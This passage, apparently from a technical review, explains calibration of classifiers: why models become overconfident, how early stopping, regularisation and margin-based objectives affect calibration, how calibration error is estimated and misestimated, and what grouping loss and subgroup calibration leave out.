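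Such models are not always overconfident. When Bai and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with an unusual curve that gets steeper just above 0.5, the fitted model became underconfident. The effect was tiny, and in simulations it appeared only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their main result also assumes no regularisation, which would usually reduce overconfidence by shrinking the weights, provided it did not make their direction too much worse.

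### Early stopping when a model can fit every label

The problem is worse when there are at least as many input features as training examples. Some set of weights then classifies every training example correctly, including those with misleading labels. The training loss therefore has no minimum, as with a network that has fitted all its training images. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the loss, makes them grow without limit while their direction converges.

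Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that, when the labels are noisy, the expected log loss on new data grows to infinity as training continues, because some of the increasingly confident predictions are wrong. They also prove that the calibration error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true probability of each case, stays above a positive constant.

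That definition is stricter than the usual one, since a constant forecast at the overall rate would fail it. But a model trained forever is also miscalibrated in the usual sense, because its confidence approaches 1 while noise in the labels keeps its accuracy below 1.

If training stops at the right time, the expected log loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The right time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so Wu and colleagues treat the result as a guarantee for an ideally tuned stopping time.

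They also connect their calibration error with accuracy. Write "excess" for the amount by which a model's error rate or log loss is above the best possible:

excess error rate ≤ 2 × √(calibration error) ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

Under the stricter definition of calibration, a calibration error of 0.0001 means the error rate is at most two percentage points above the best possible. The bound does not hold for ordinary calibration, so it does not prove that ordinary calibration improves accuracy.

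Early stopping can also improve accuracy directly. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any model that fits every training label has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs far fewer examples, because the number grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. Calibration and accuracy improve together here because stopping early limits overfitting, and neither improvement has to cause the other.

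### The best regularisation for each part of the loss

Stopping early works much like penalising large weights. For each stopping time, Wu and colleagues identify a penalty strength whose solution points within 45 degrees of the weights gradient descent reached. Both techniques change the length and direction of the weights, and the stopping time or penalty strength that gives the best length may not give the best direction.

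Berta and colleagues worked this out for penalised logistic regression in their Gaussian model. In one example, there are half as many input features as training examples, and the best possible error rate is 10%. Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalty strengths, and the total log loss is lowest at a strength between them. Choosing the strength with the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the weights gives a log loss 2% lower than minimising the total directly. With other settings, the reduction is as large as 25%.

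As the penalty weakens, either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first, depending on the data. Calibration error is usually first when most inputs are about equally informative, as in Berta and colleagues' experiments on photographs. If only a few of many inputs are informative, refinement error usually reaches its minimum first, and they suggest that genomics may be an example of this second case.

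In the Gaussian model, error rate and refinement error both depend only on expertise, so the penalty strength that minimises refinement error also maximises accuracy. Choosing the strength that gives the best calibration would needlessly reduce accuracy whenever the two strengths differ.

### Margins and sharpness in neural networks

A neural network that has fitted its training set is in a similar position to the overparameterised logistic model. Morosini and colleagues analyse its calibration through the margin m, the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. With K classes, they prove that

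ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of exp(−m)

The proof starts with a single prediction, scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between that score and the confidence is at most 1 minus the probability given to the true class, which is at most (K − 1) × exp(−m). Morosini and colleagues state the bound for robust margins, the smallest margins within a small distance of each input. Robust margins can't be larger than ordinary margins, so their bound is looser.

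Even the tighter version is of little use on most test sets. Every mistake adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged, so the average is at least the error rate. With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, the bound is at least 1.8, although ECE can't exceed 1. The bound can be informative only when the error rate is below 11%, and none of the networks in the paper's main test comparison was that accurate.

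The result is more useful on training data. If the network classifies every training example correctly, ECE equals 1 minus the average confidence and is at least 1/K times the average of exp(−m), where m is the margin. The same average limits the sharpness of the loss, as long as the logits are not too sensitive to changes in the weights. So ECE and sharpness must both shrink as margins grow late in training.

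Morosini and colleagues found that the two also moved together much earlier. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, and calculated the correlation between ECE and sharpness over the course of training. The figures are averages over four learning rates:

| Optimiser | Correlation on training images | Correlation on test images |
|---|---|---|
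| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The correlation was strong for most optimisers on training images, but it almost vanished for AdamW and Muon on test images. Even the high values are weak evidence that sharpness causes miscalibration, because any two quantities that rise and fall at similar times in training will be correlated. SAM lowered sharpness without lowering the peak in training ECE, which also counts against a direct causal link.

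The Muon optimiser rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. Networks trained with it had near-zero training ECE but made overconfident test predictions, which Morosini and colleagues attribute to the unusually large margins Muon produced on training images. However, the pattern is not unique to Muon. When they trained a 20-layer ResNet on log loss, training ECE was at most 0.6% with each of four optimisers, but test ECE was 6.5% with Muon and 8.1% with SGD.

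### CalMO

Based on the margin analysis, Morosini and colleagues developed a training objective called CalMO (Calibration with Margin Objective), which adds two penalties to log loss. The first penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and for a copy altered slightly to raise the loss as much as possible. The second penalises margins that change quickly as the image changes. Together, the penalties encourage large margins both on the training images and near them.

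They compared CalMO with other losses by training the ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. Each cell gives test accuracy and then test ECE, both as percentages:

| Optimiser | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2 / 8.1 | 81.0 / 8.2 | 78.0 / 2.9 | 80.1 / 5.6 |
| AdamW | 80.7 / 6.1 | 85.8 / 5.9 | 80.5 / 4.2 | 83.2 / 4.5 |
| Muon | 80.3 / 6.5 | 82.4 / 4.5 | 78.7 / 2.5 | 81.7 / 1.9 |
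| SAM | 85.0 / 2.0 | 86.2 / 6.7 | 84.0 / 8.9 | 85.8 / 1.7 |

CalMO had higher accuracy and lower ECE than log loss with every optimiser. Its clearest success was with Muon, where ECE was about 5% with either penalty alone and 1.9% with both. With SGD, the penalty on quickly changing margins alone gave slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower ECE than the full objective. Focal loss had a lower ECE than CalMO with SGD and AdamW, though its results varied more between runs.

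The comparison does not include temperature scaling, so it doesn't show how much of CalMO's advantage would remain after recalibration. The networks were also far less accurate than Berta and colleagues' ResNet-18, which was right about 95% of the time on the same dataset. Such networks have a lot to gain from any regularisation, and Morosini and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to regularisation under a fixed training budget.

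Label smoothing gave the highest accuracy with all four optimisers but never the lowest ECE. With SAM, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points over log loss but more than tripled ECE, so better calibration did not cause the gain in accuracy.

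## How calibration error is estimated, and how the estimates mislead

Many comparisons in the earlier sections rest on estimated differences in ECE of a percentage point or two. The exact ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy without any binning, and it can't be determined from a finite test set if confidence varies continuously. A binned estimate can be too low, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin, or too high, because chance variation looks like miscalibration. Newer estimators reduce these errors, but they don't all measure the same thing, and they can rank the same two models differently.

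### Why a finite test set does not reveal the exact error

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 cases a slightly different probability close to 0.5, and the event happens in about half of them, with no visible pattern. The true probability may be 0.5 in every case, which would make the model almost perfectly calibrated. Or the score may determine the outcome, with the event always happening at 0.5001 and never at 0.5002, in a pattern that changes too quickly to see. The average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities would then be about 0.25. Because no score occurs twice, the data look the same under both possibilities. An estimate of 0.125 is wrong by 0.125 under either one, and any other estimate is further off under one of them.

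*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a general version of this limit. If a model's scores cover some interval around c, then for every estimator of the squared calibration error there is a data distribution on which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, or close to it. The limit doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Real models are unlikely to behave so erratically, but anyone relying on an estimator has to assume that they don't.

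Ordinary ECE also has no unbiased estimator, because it uses an absolute value. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this even for a model that always predicts 0.5. If the true rate of the event is θ, that model's exact ECE is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, and no polynomial has a sharp corner, as |θ − 0.5| does at 0.5. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial, which is why several of the corrections below work only for squared gaps.

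### Opposite errors cancel inside a bin

Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.7. Half its predictions have confidence 0.62 and are right 52% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.68 and are right 78% of the time. Confidence is off by 0.1 in both halves, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so its measured gap is zero.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error but can miss almost all of it. For any fixed set of bins, they construct data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

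They also looked for hidden miscalibration in a real network, a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They recalibrated it with 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to set the bins and measured its error on another 25,000. The error, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose significantly with more. They concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. But using more bins also adds noise, which can raise the estimate, so the rise alone doesn't prove that wider bins were hiding miscalibration.

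### Noise looks like miscalibration

Suppose a model predicts very nearly 0.5 for each of 100 cases, and the true probability is 0.5 every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its measured ECE will usually be above zero because the event rarely happens in exactly 50 of the 100 cases. The measured ECE averages about 0.04 if all the cases fall in one bin, and about 0.12 if they fall in ten bins of ten. It is higher with ten bins because the event's frequency varies more in small groups, and ECE uses absolute gaps, so a gap above 0.5 in one bin doesn't cancel a gap below 0.5 in another.

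For a perfectly calibrated model, the average measured gap in a bin of n cases with true rate q is roughly

0.8 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

On a fixed test set, the noise in an estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) grows with about the square root of the number of bins. This matters most for well-calibrated models. If a perfectly calibrated network had confidences close to 0.95 on 10,000 test images, 15 bins of equal size would give it an ECE of about 0.7% from sampling noise alone. After temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' ResNet-110 had an ECE of 0.83% on CIFAR-10. Their bins had equal widths, which probably reduced the noise by putting most predictions in the top bin, but differences of a few tenths of a percentage point at this level still mean little.

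Tao and colleagues found the same effect in their collection of small networks. ECE rose with the number of bins both before and after temperature scaling, but much more steeply afterwards, when it doubled at 100 bins and grew fivefold at 500. Noise could explain most of this, since going from 100 to 500 bins should multiply the noise by about √5, or 2.2, and ECE grew 2.5 times. The number of bins matters less before scaling because real miscalibration makes up more of the measured ECE. Tao and colleagues recommend measuring ECE after recalibration with several numbers of bins. This shows how much the estimate depends on the number of bins, but not which estimate is closest to the truth.

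### Subtracting the noise

Meteorologists worked out a correction for squared gaps, which Kumar and colleagues brought into machine learning. It subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin:

debiased squared error = Σₘ (n(m) / n) × [(acc(m) − conf(m))² − acc(m)(1 − acc(m)) / (n(m) − 1)]

In the coin example, the average squared gap is 0.0025 with one bin of 100 and 0.025 with ten bins of ten. In each case, the debiased estimate subtracts a term with the same average as the squared gap, so the estimate is zero on average, though it can be negative on a particular sample.

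Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. To estimate a given squared calibration error to within half its value, the uncorrected method needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the debiased method needs one proportional to the square root of that number. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the sample the uncorrected method needs but only doubles it for the debiased method. On CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were much closer to the value measured on a larger set, especially with many bins or few images.

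The correction removes noise but can't recover errors that cancelled out within a bin. Kumar and colleagues also proposed a correction for ordinary ECE. This correction worked well in their experiments but came without a guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues' other solution is to change the model. They fit a smooth recalibration function, sort its outputs into bins, and replace each output with the average output in its bin. The model then produces only a limited number of different probabilities, each many times, so its calibration error can be measured without errors at different probabilities cancelling out within a bin. Averaging the outputs loses detail, which can raise the Brier score, but they prove that the rise is small with many bins.

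### Choosing the bins

Most of a neural network's confidences are close to 1, so with equal-width bins, the top bin holds most of the predictions and the others hold too few for a reliable estimate. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, avoid this.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias in estimates of calibration error. They took ten image classifiers and fitted one curve to each network's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They generated artificial test sets from these curves, calculated the exact calibration error from the same curves, and compared each estimate with it. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets, for every binned method they tried.

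They also proposed a rule for the number of bins, called ECE-sweep:

1. Start with two equal-mass bins.
2. Add one bin at a time and recalculate the accuracy in each.
3. Stop when accuracy no longer rises steadily from the least confident bin to the most confident.
4. Calculate the error with the last number of bins before that happened.

ECE-sweep assumes that a network's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so it treats any dip as noise. In the simulations, it had about 30% less bias on average than the debiased method. It had an advantage there because all the simulated accuracy curves rose steadily, consistent with its assumption. When Roelofs and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated models, the debiased method did better.

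Their results also cast doubt on training penalties that measure calibration error on small batches, because simple estimates from fewer than about 1,000 examples may reflect the spread of the network's confidences more than its calibration.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, worked out how the best number of bins depends on the sample. With B equal-width bins and n test cases, they prove that the average difference between measured and exact ECE is at most

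(1 + L)/B + √(2B log 2 / n)

L is a limit on how steeply the true rate changes as the predicted probability changes. The first term covers the calibration error hidden by averaging within bins, and it shrinks as B grows. The second covers sampling noise and grows with B. The sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. It then shrinks like 1 over the cube root of n, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

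With 10,000 cases and L = 1, the best number of bins is about 49, but the bound is still 0.12, which is larger than most ECEs in this field. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the number of bins should grow than for judging a particular measurement. Futami and Fujisawa also show that a smoother relation between predictions and outcomes would not improve this rate for either kind of bin.

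Estimation is harder still when a company hides its language model's probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use a setting in some interfaces that adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. With a suitable constant, the model answers "true" to a true-or-false question exactly when its original probability for "true" is above a chosen threshold. One such answer per question is enough to estimate ECE, but halving the bound on the estimate's error takes 32 times as many questions, compared with eight times as many when the probabilities are visible.

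### Exact ECE can jump

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's predictions can greatly change its exact ECE. Suppose cases fall into two equal groups, and an event always happens in the first and never in the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case has an exact ECE of zero. Shifting each prediction by 0.001 away from the true label, to 0.499 in the first group and 0.501 in the second, raises the exact ECE to 0.501.

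The binned estimate of ECE depends on where the bin boundaries lie. For example, a model might predict 0.499 for half of the examples and 0.501 for the other half, with one half all positive and the other all negative. Fifteen equal-width bins put both predictions in the same bin, so the measured ECE is close to zero. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the predictions, so the measured ECE is about 0.5.

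In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues proposed an alternative, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 calibrates the model. Moving the predictions by an average of 0.001 changes the distance by at most 0.001, so a small change in the predictions can't cause a large change in the distance. The distance is also never larger than the exact ECE, because replacing each prediction with the true rate among cases that received it calibrates the model and moves the predictions by an average equal to the exact ECE. The smooth calibration error from the previous section is closely related to this distance, and the two approach zero together.

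Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran followed this in 2024 with smooth ECE, a practical measure that needs no bins. Berta and colleagues describe the calculation for two classes:

1. For each case, subtract the predicted probability from the outcome (0 or 1), and place the result on a line at the predicted probability.
2. Blur these values along the line with a bell curve of width σ, so that nearby positive and negative values cancel.
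3. Add up the absolute size of what remains and divide by the number of cases.
4. Repeat with different widths until the answer equals σ.

Because of the last step, the user doesn't have to choose the amount of blurring. For the model that predicts 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE is about 0.02. It would shrink towards zero if the predictions moved closer to 0.5.

Because both measures are continuous, that model scores as almost perfectly calibrated on both, even though it is wrong every time if someone treats a prediction above 0.5 as a "yes". The measures suit people who regard 0.499 and 0.501 as the same forecast, but can mislead someone who acts on a sharp threshold between the two.

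### Measuring how much recalibration helps

V-ECE estimates calibration error by testing on held-out data whether recalibration helps. (The V stands for "variational", because the method looks for the best recalibration function.) Berta and Holzmüller's earlier work on early stopping measured the drop in a proper loss after recalibration, but that gives only calibration errors such as the average squared gap. V-ECE extends the idea to ordinary ECE. For two classes, the algorithm is:

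1. Split the labelled test data into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four of the parts. The recommended version starts with temperature scaling and then adds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the remaining error.
3. Apply the function to the fifth part, and note whether it raises or lowers each prediction.
4. Score each case as the outcome minus the original prediction if the function raised it, and as the original prediction minus the outcome if the function lowered it.
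5. Repeat until each part has been held out once, then average the scores. If the result is negative, report zero.

Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for a group of cases whose true rate is 0.8, and the recalibration function correctly lowers the prediction. A case scores −0.1 if the event happens and 0.9 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.1, which equals the gap between the predicted 0.9 and the true 0.8. If the function had raised the prediction, the average would have been −0.1.

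The recalibration function therefore only has to identify whether confidence is too high or too low, not by how much. Mistakes about the direction can only lower the average estimate, so V-ECE never overstates the exact ECE on average before negative results are replaced with zero. This replacement reintroduces a small upward bias when the true error is no larger than the noise. The same calculation can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

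To estimate squared calibration error, V-ECE compares the Brier score before and after recalibration. This error is harder to estimate than ordinary ECE, because the estimate reaches the true value only if the recalibration function finds the exact true rates. In Berta and colleagues' tests on two-class models, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the ordinary ECE but less than half of the squared calibration error.

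V-ECE also works for the whole probability vector with many classes, where binning quickly becomes impractical. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, its estimate was typically about 70% of the true error. An older method, which smooths over similar probability vectors, typically gave an estimate more than twice the true error.

### Comparing neighbours

In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed rankECE, which estimates the average squared gap for two-class models. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages:

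rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁), summing over neighbouring pairs in sorted order

The predicted probability is f and the outcome is y. Neighbours have almost the same prediction, so they should have almost the same true rate. If the model predicts about 0.9 and the true rate is 0.8, each error y − f averages −0.1, and the product of two neighbours' errors averages 0.01, the correct squared gap. In the coin example the product averages zero. Squaring a single error would count its noise as miscalibration, but the noise in two separate outcomes is independent, so it averages out of the product.

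Chatterjee and Barber prove that, on average, rankECE does not exceed the exact squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n. Here n is the sample size, and V is the total amount by which the gap between prediction and true rate rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. V is small for a typical model, so the shortfall soon becomes negligible as n grows.

Bins can miss calibration error that rankECE detects. For example, if a model's predictions are alternately 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low, in 25 cycles across the range, the exact squared calibration error is 0.04. Ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of this 0.04, however much data there is, while the average rankECE is at least 0.037 with 10,000 cases.

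In a test on four language models that classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was closer to the reference value than ordinary binning was. The binning estimates depended heavily on the number of bins, and with one bin for every 20 reviews they stayed too high. Debiased binning, which removes that kind of error, was not included, so the comparison doesn't show that rankECE is better than the best binned method.

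RankECE also provides a quick test of whether a model is miscalibrated. With 100 predictions close to 0.5, the test rejects perfect calibration at the 5% level only if the estimated squared error exceeds about 0.04, which corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points.

### How the estimators compare

In this table, "two" includes the top answer of a classifier with more classes, since that answer is either right or wrong.

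| Estimator | What it estimates | Bias | Continuous? | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | Average gap | Too low from cancellation, too high from noise | No | Two |
| Debiased | Average squared gap | Corrects for noise but not cancellation | No | Two |
| ECE-sweep | Average or squared gap | Less than binned ECE in simulations | No | Two |
| Smooth ECE | Smoothed gap, related to distance from calibration | Too high from noise | Yes | Two |
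| V-ECE | Average gap, squared gap and others | Usually too low | No | Any number |
| rankECE | Average squared gap | Slightly too low | No | Two |

Berta and colleagues tested many of these methods on 176 two-class models for tabular data, eight for each of 22 datasets. To know the true error, they learned a realistic relation between predictions and outcomes from one part of the data, treated it as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. These are their detailed results for ordinary ECE:

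| Estimator | Typical estimate ÷ true ECE | Estimates that were too high | Average error ÷ average true ECE | Correlation with true ranking | Found the best-calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% | 0.79 | 59% |
| Equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% | 0.71 | 41% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% | 0.78 | 45% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% | 0.66 | 32% |

The comparison is a little unfair to smooth ECE, which isn't meant to estimate the exact ECE. According to the paper's text, V-ECE is significantly more accurate than debiased binning for squared gaps, but the paper's detailed results show no significant difference.

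### When the choice changes which model looks better

For two-class models, V-ECE gave the most accurate values in the table but was the worst at ranking the models. Berta and colleagues explain that if an estimator overstates the error of every model on a dataset by a similar amount, the order stays the same. Someone who only wants to choose between two-class models may therefore do better with a biased estimator. With more than two classes, V-ECE was both the most accurate and the best at ranking models.

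The bias in measured ECE can differ between models. Suppose there are 100 cases, ten at each of the true probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. One model predicts each true probability exactly, and another predicts 0.5 every time. Both are perfectly calibrated. With ten equal-width bins, the informed model has a measured ECE of about 0.10 on average, because its predictions are spread over ten small bins. The constant model has about 0.03. The constant model would therefore usually have the better ECE, even though it doesn't distinguish between cases. The informed model would have the better Brier score on average (0.17 against 0.25).

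The choice of estimator matters less when models differ greatly in calibration. Tao and colleagues found that, before temperature scaling, most calibration measures ranked their networks in a similar order. The main exceptions were the classwise measures, one of which tended to reverse the order on ImageNet. After scaling, the networks differed less in calibration, and their rankings depended heavily on the number of bins.

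The estimator can also change which recalibration method an engineer picks. Roelofs and colleagues chose among temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning for each of their ten networks. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three networks, while choosing by ECE-sweep did so for seven.

No estimator can reliably distinguish models whose calibration differs by less than the noise in the test set. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, even ECE-sweep needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 it could detect only errors above 10%.

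## What calibration error leaves out even when measured exactly

If a classifier's calibration error is exactly zero, its scores are right on average among cases that share a score. But those cases could still have very different true probabilities, and the scores could be wrong for a subgroup or a new population.

### One score for different cases

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients, whose illness rates are 0.5 and 0.9. Overall, 70% of the patients with this score are ill, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that gave each group its own rate would score 0.17, the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1. The difference of 0.04 is the grouping loss. Under the Brier score, it equals the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. Grouping loss is one part of refinement error, and the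 other is the loss that even the true probabilities would have:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

0.21 = 0 + 0.04 + 0.17

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Predicting "ill" for everyone is right 70% of the time, and no other rule does better, because in the first group either answer is right half the time. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a similar example of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, although every individual probability is wrong. Recalibration can't help, because it replaces 0.7 with the same number for both groups.

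Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe grouping loss as the information a model discards when it reduces its inputs to a score. Under log loss, it equals the mutual information between the outcome and the inputs given the score, which is how much the inputs would still reduce uncertainty about the outcome once the score is known. It is zero only if the score determines the true probability.

The irreducible loss also depends on which inputs are available. If a new blood test split the patients with a rate of 0.5 into two equal groups, with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, their irreducible loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. Reducing the irreducible loss therefore requires better inputs, while a better model can reduce the grouping loss using the same inputs.

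Combining calibrated models can also produce a miscalibrated one. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and two tests make independent errors. Each test gives a calibrated score of 0.8 when positive and 0.2 when negative. If both are positive, the average score is 0.8, but the true probability of illness is about 0.94.

### Grouping loss in real networks

Nobody observes the true probability of a single case, so researchers can't calculate grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate it by looking for differences that a network's confidence misses:

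1. Sort the test cases into 15 bins by confidence.
2. Use half of the cases to train a decision tree for each bin. The tree divides the cases into regions with different accuracy, using features from the layer before the network's output.
3. On the other half, compare the accuracy in each region with the accuracy of its whole bin, and average the squared differences.
4. Subtract the part due to sampling noise and the part due to mixing different confidences in one bin.

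The result estimates a lower bound, because it misses any differences within a region. These are results for four networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Both losses are average squared gaps for the top answer:

| Network | Calibration error, ImageNet | Calibration error, ImageNet-R | Grouping loss, ImageNet | Grouping loss, ImageNet-R |
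|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| ViT B-16 | 0.004 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.003 | 0.096 | 0.001 | 0.044 |

The method found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R, it found substantial grouping loss in most networks, and for both ConvNeXt networks this loss was larger than the calibration error. Recalibrating ConvNeXt Tiny on labelled ImageNet-R images brought its calibration error close to zero, but its estimated grouping loss was still 0.039. The network remained overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others.

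A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern. Its estimated grouping loss was zero on topics it was trained on and 0.015 on new ones. An estimate of zero doesn't prove there is no grouping loss, because the decision tree may have missed the relevant groups.

### Calibration with more than two classes

With more than two classes, zero calibration error also means different things depending on the definition. The ten scans in the opening section had perfectly calibrated top answers, but their full-vector calibration error under the Brier score was 0.08, because the model had swapped the probabilities of the other two classes. Classwise calibration would catch that mistake, but it can miss others. Here are six equally common kinds of case, with probabilities for classes A, B and C:

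| Model's probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The top answer always has confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Each class is also calibrated on its own. For example, the model gives class A a probability of 0.1 in two rows, where the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. But the model's probabilities for classes A and B are wrong in every row, so it fails the full-vector test.

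Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for both the Brier score and log loss, the calibration error of the top answer can't exceed that of the full probability vector. So if the top-answer error is high, the full vector is miscalibrated too.

### Calibration within subgroups

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition is

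P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, X is in group g) = p, for every score p and every group g

In practice, the two sides only need to be close. The model that gave 0.7 to both groups of patients is not multicalibrated if the collection includes those groups. The constant forecaster also fails if any group's rate differs from the overall rate. Multicalibration therefore requires a model to distinguish groups with different rates, but the model may still miss differences within each group.

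Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) show in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* that good average calibration can hide a badly calibrated group. They asked Mistral-7B, a language model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people, and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, and calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They propose recalibrating each group separately, which improved the Brier score in their experiments.

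Testing for multicalibration takes far more labelled data than testing overall calibration. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 cases. Ten score bins and 20 separate groups give 200 rates to estimate, which requires about 80,000 cases if the cases are spread evenly. Overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, can reduce this total because one case counts towards several groups. But the number of groups can grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no features combine to give 1,024. Testing each of the 200 rates with a 5% false-positive rate would also flag about ten of them in a perfectly multicalibrated model.

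### Calibration in a new population

Grouping loss can turn into calibration error when the population changes. Suppose a new clinic uses the model that gives 0.7 to both groups of patients, and 80% of the clinic's patients with that score come from the lower-risk group. Their illness rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, so the score is now 12 percentage points too high, although the risk within each group hasn't changed. If the model had given the groups scores of 0.5 and 0.9, it would have stayed calibrated. But even perfect scores can become wrong if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as with the technicians' marks on X-rays.

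Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that any classifier is calibrated with respect to the distribution its own probabilities describe, so a claim of calibration means little without a named population.

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that classifiers' calibration generally got worse as test data moved further from the training data, even after temperature scaling on unshifted data. In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise measured higher calibration error on ImageNet-R than on ordinary ImageNet for 26 of 27 networks, all except ConvNeXt Tiny. Sharifdeen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of medical images from different sources showed that the problem persists in newer systems.

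### What calibration guarantees a decision-maker

If a model is calibrated for the population in question, someone who treats its scores as true probabilities makes the best decisions that the scores alone allow. Foster and Hart prove a converse for sequences of forecasts, showing that following the forecasts leaves no regret, whatever the bounded utility function, only if the forecasts are calibrated. This regret doesn't include what could have been gained by using a better model.

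Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, measure both kinds of loss for yes-or-no decisions. Let t be the threshold above which treatment is worthwhile, and c the true illness rate among patients with a given score. Scale the costs so that one needless treatment and one missed illness add up to 1. The loss from miscalibration is then

|c − t| if the score and c fall on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise

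A badly calibrated score therefore does no harm if it leads to the same decision as the true rate, but grouping loss can do harm even when calibration is perfect. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 in the example with a score of 0.7. The doctor treats everyone, although patients in the group with a rate of 0.5 would be better off untreated. Those patients lose 0.1 on average, which makes the average loss over both groups 0.05. With a threshold of 0.45, treating everyone is the right decision, so there is no loss.

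If G is the grouping loss at a score, and c is at least t, they prove that the average loss from grouping lies between

G − (1 − c)(c − t), or zero if that is negative

and

½ × (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

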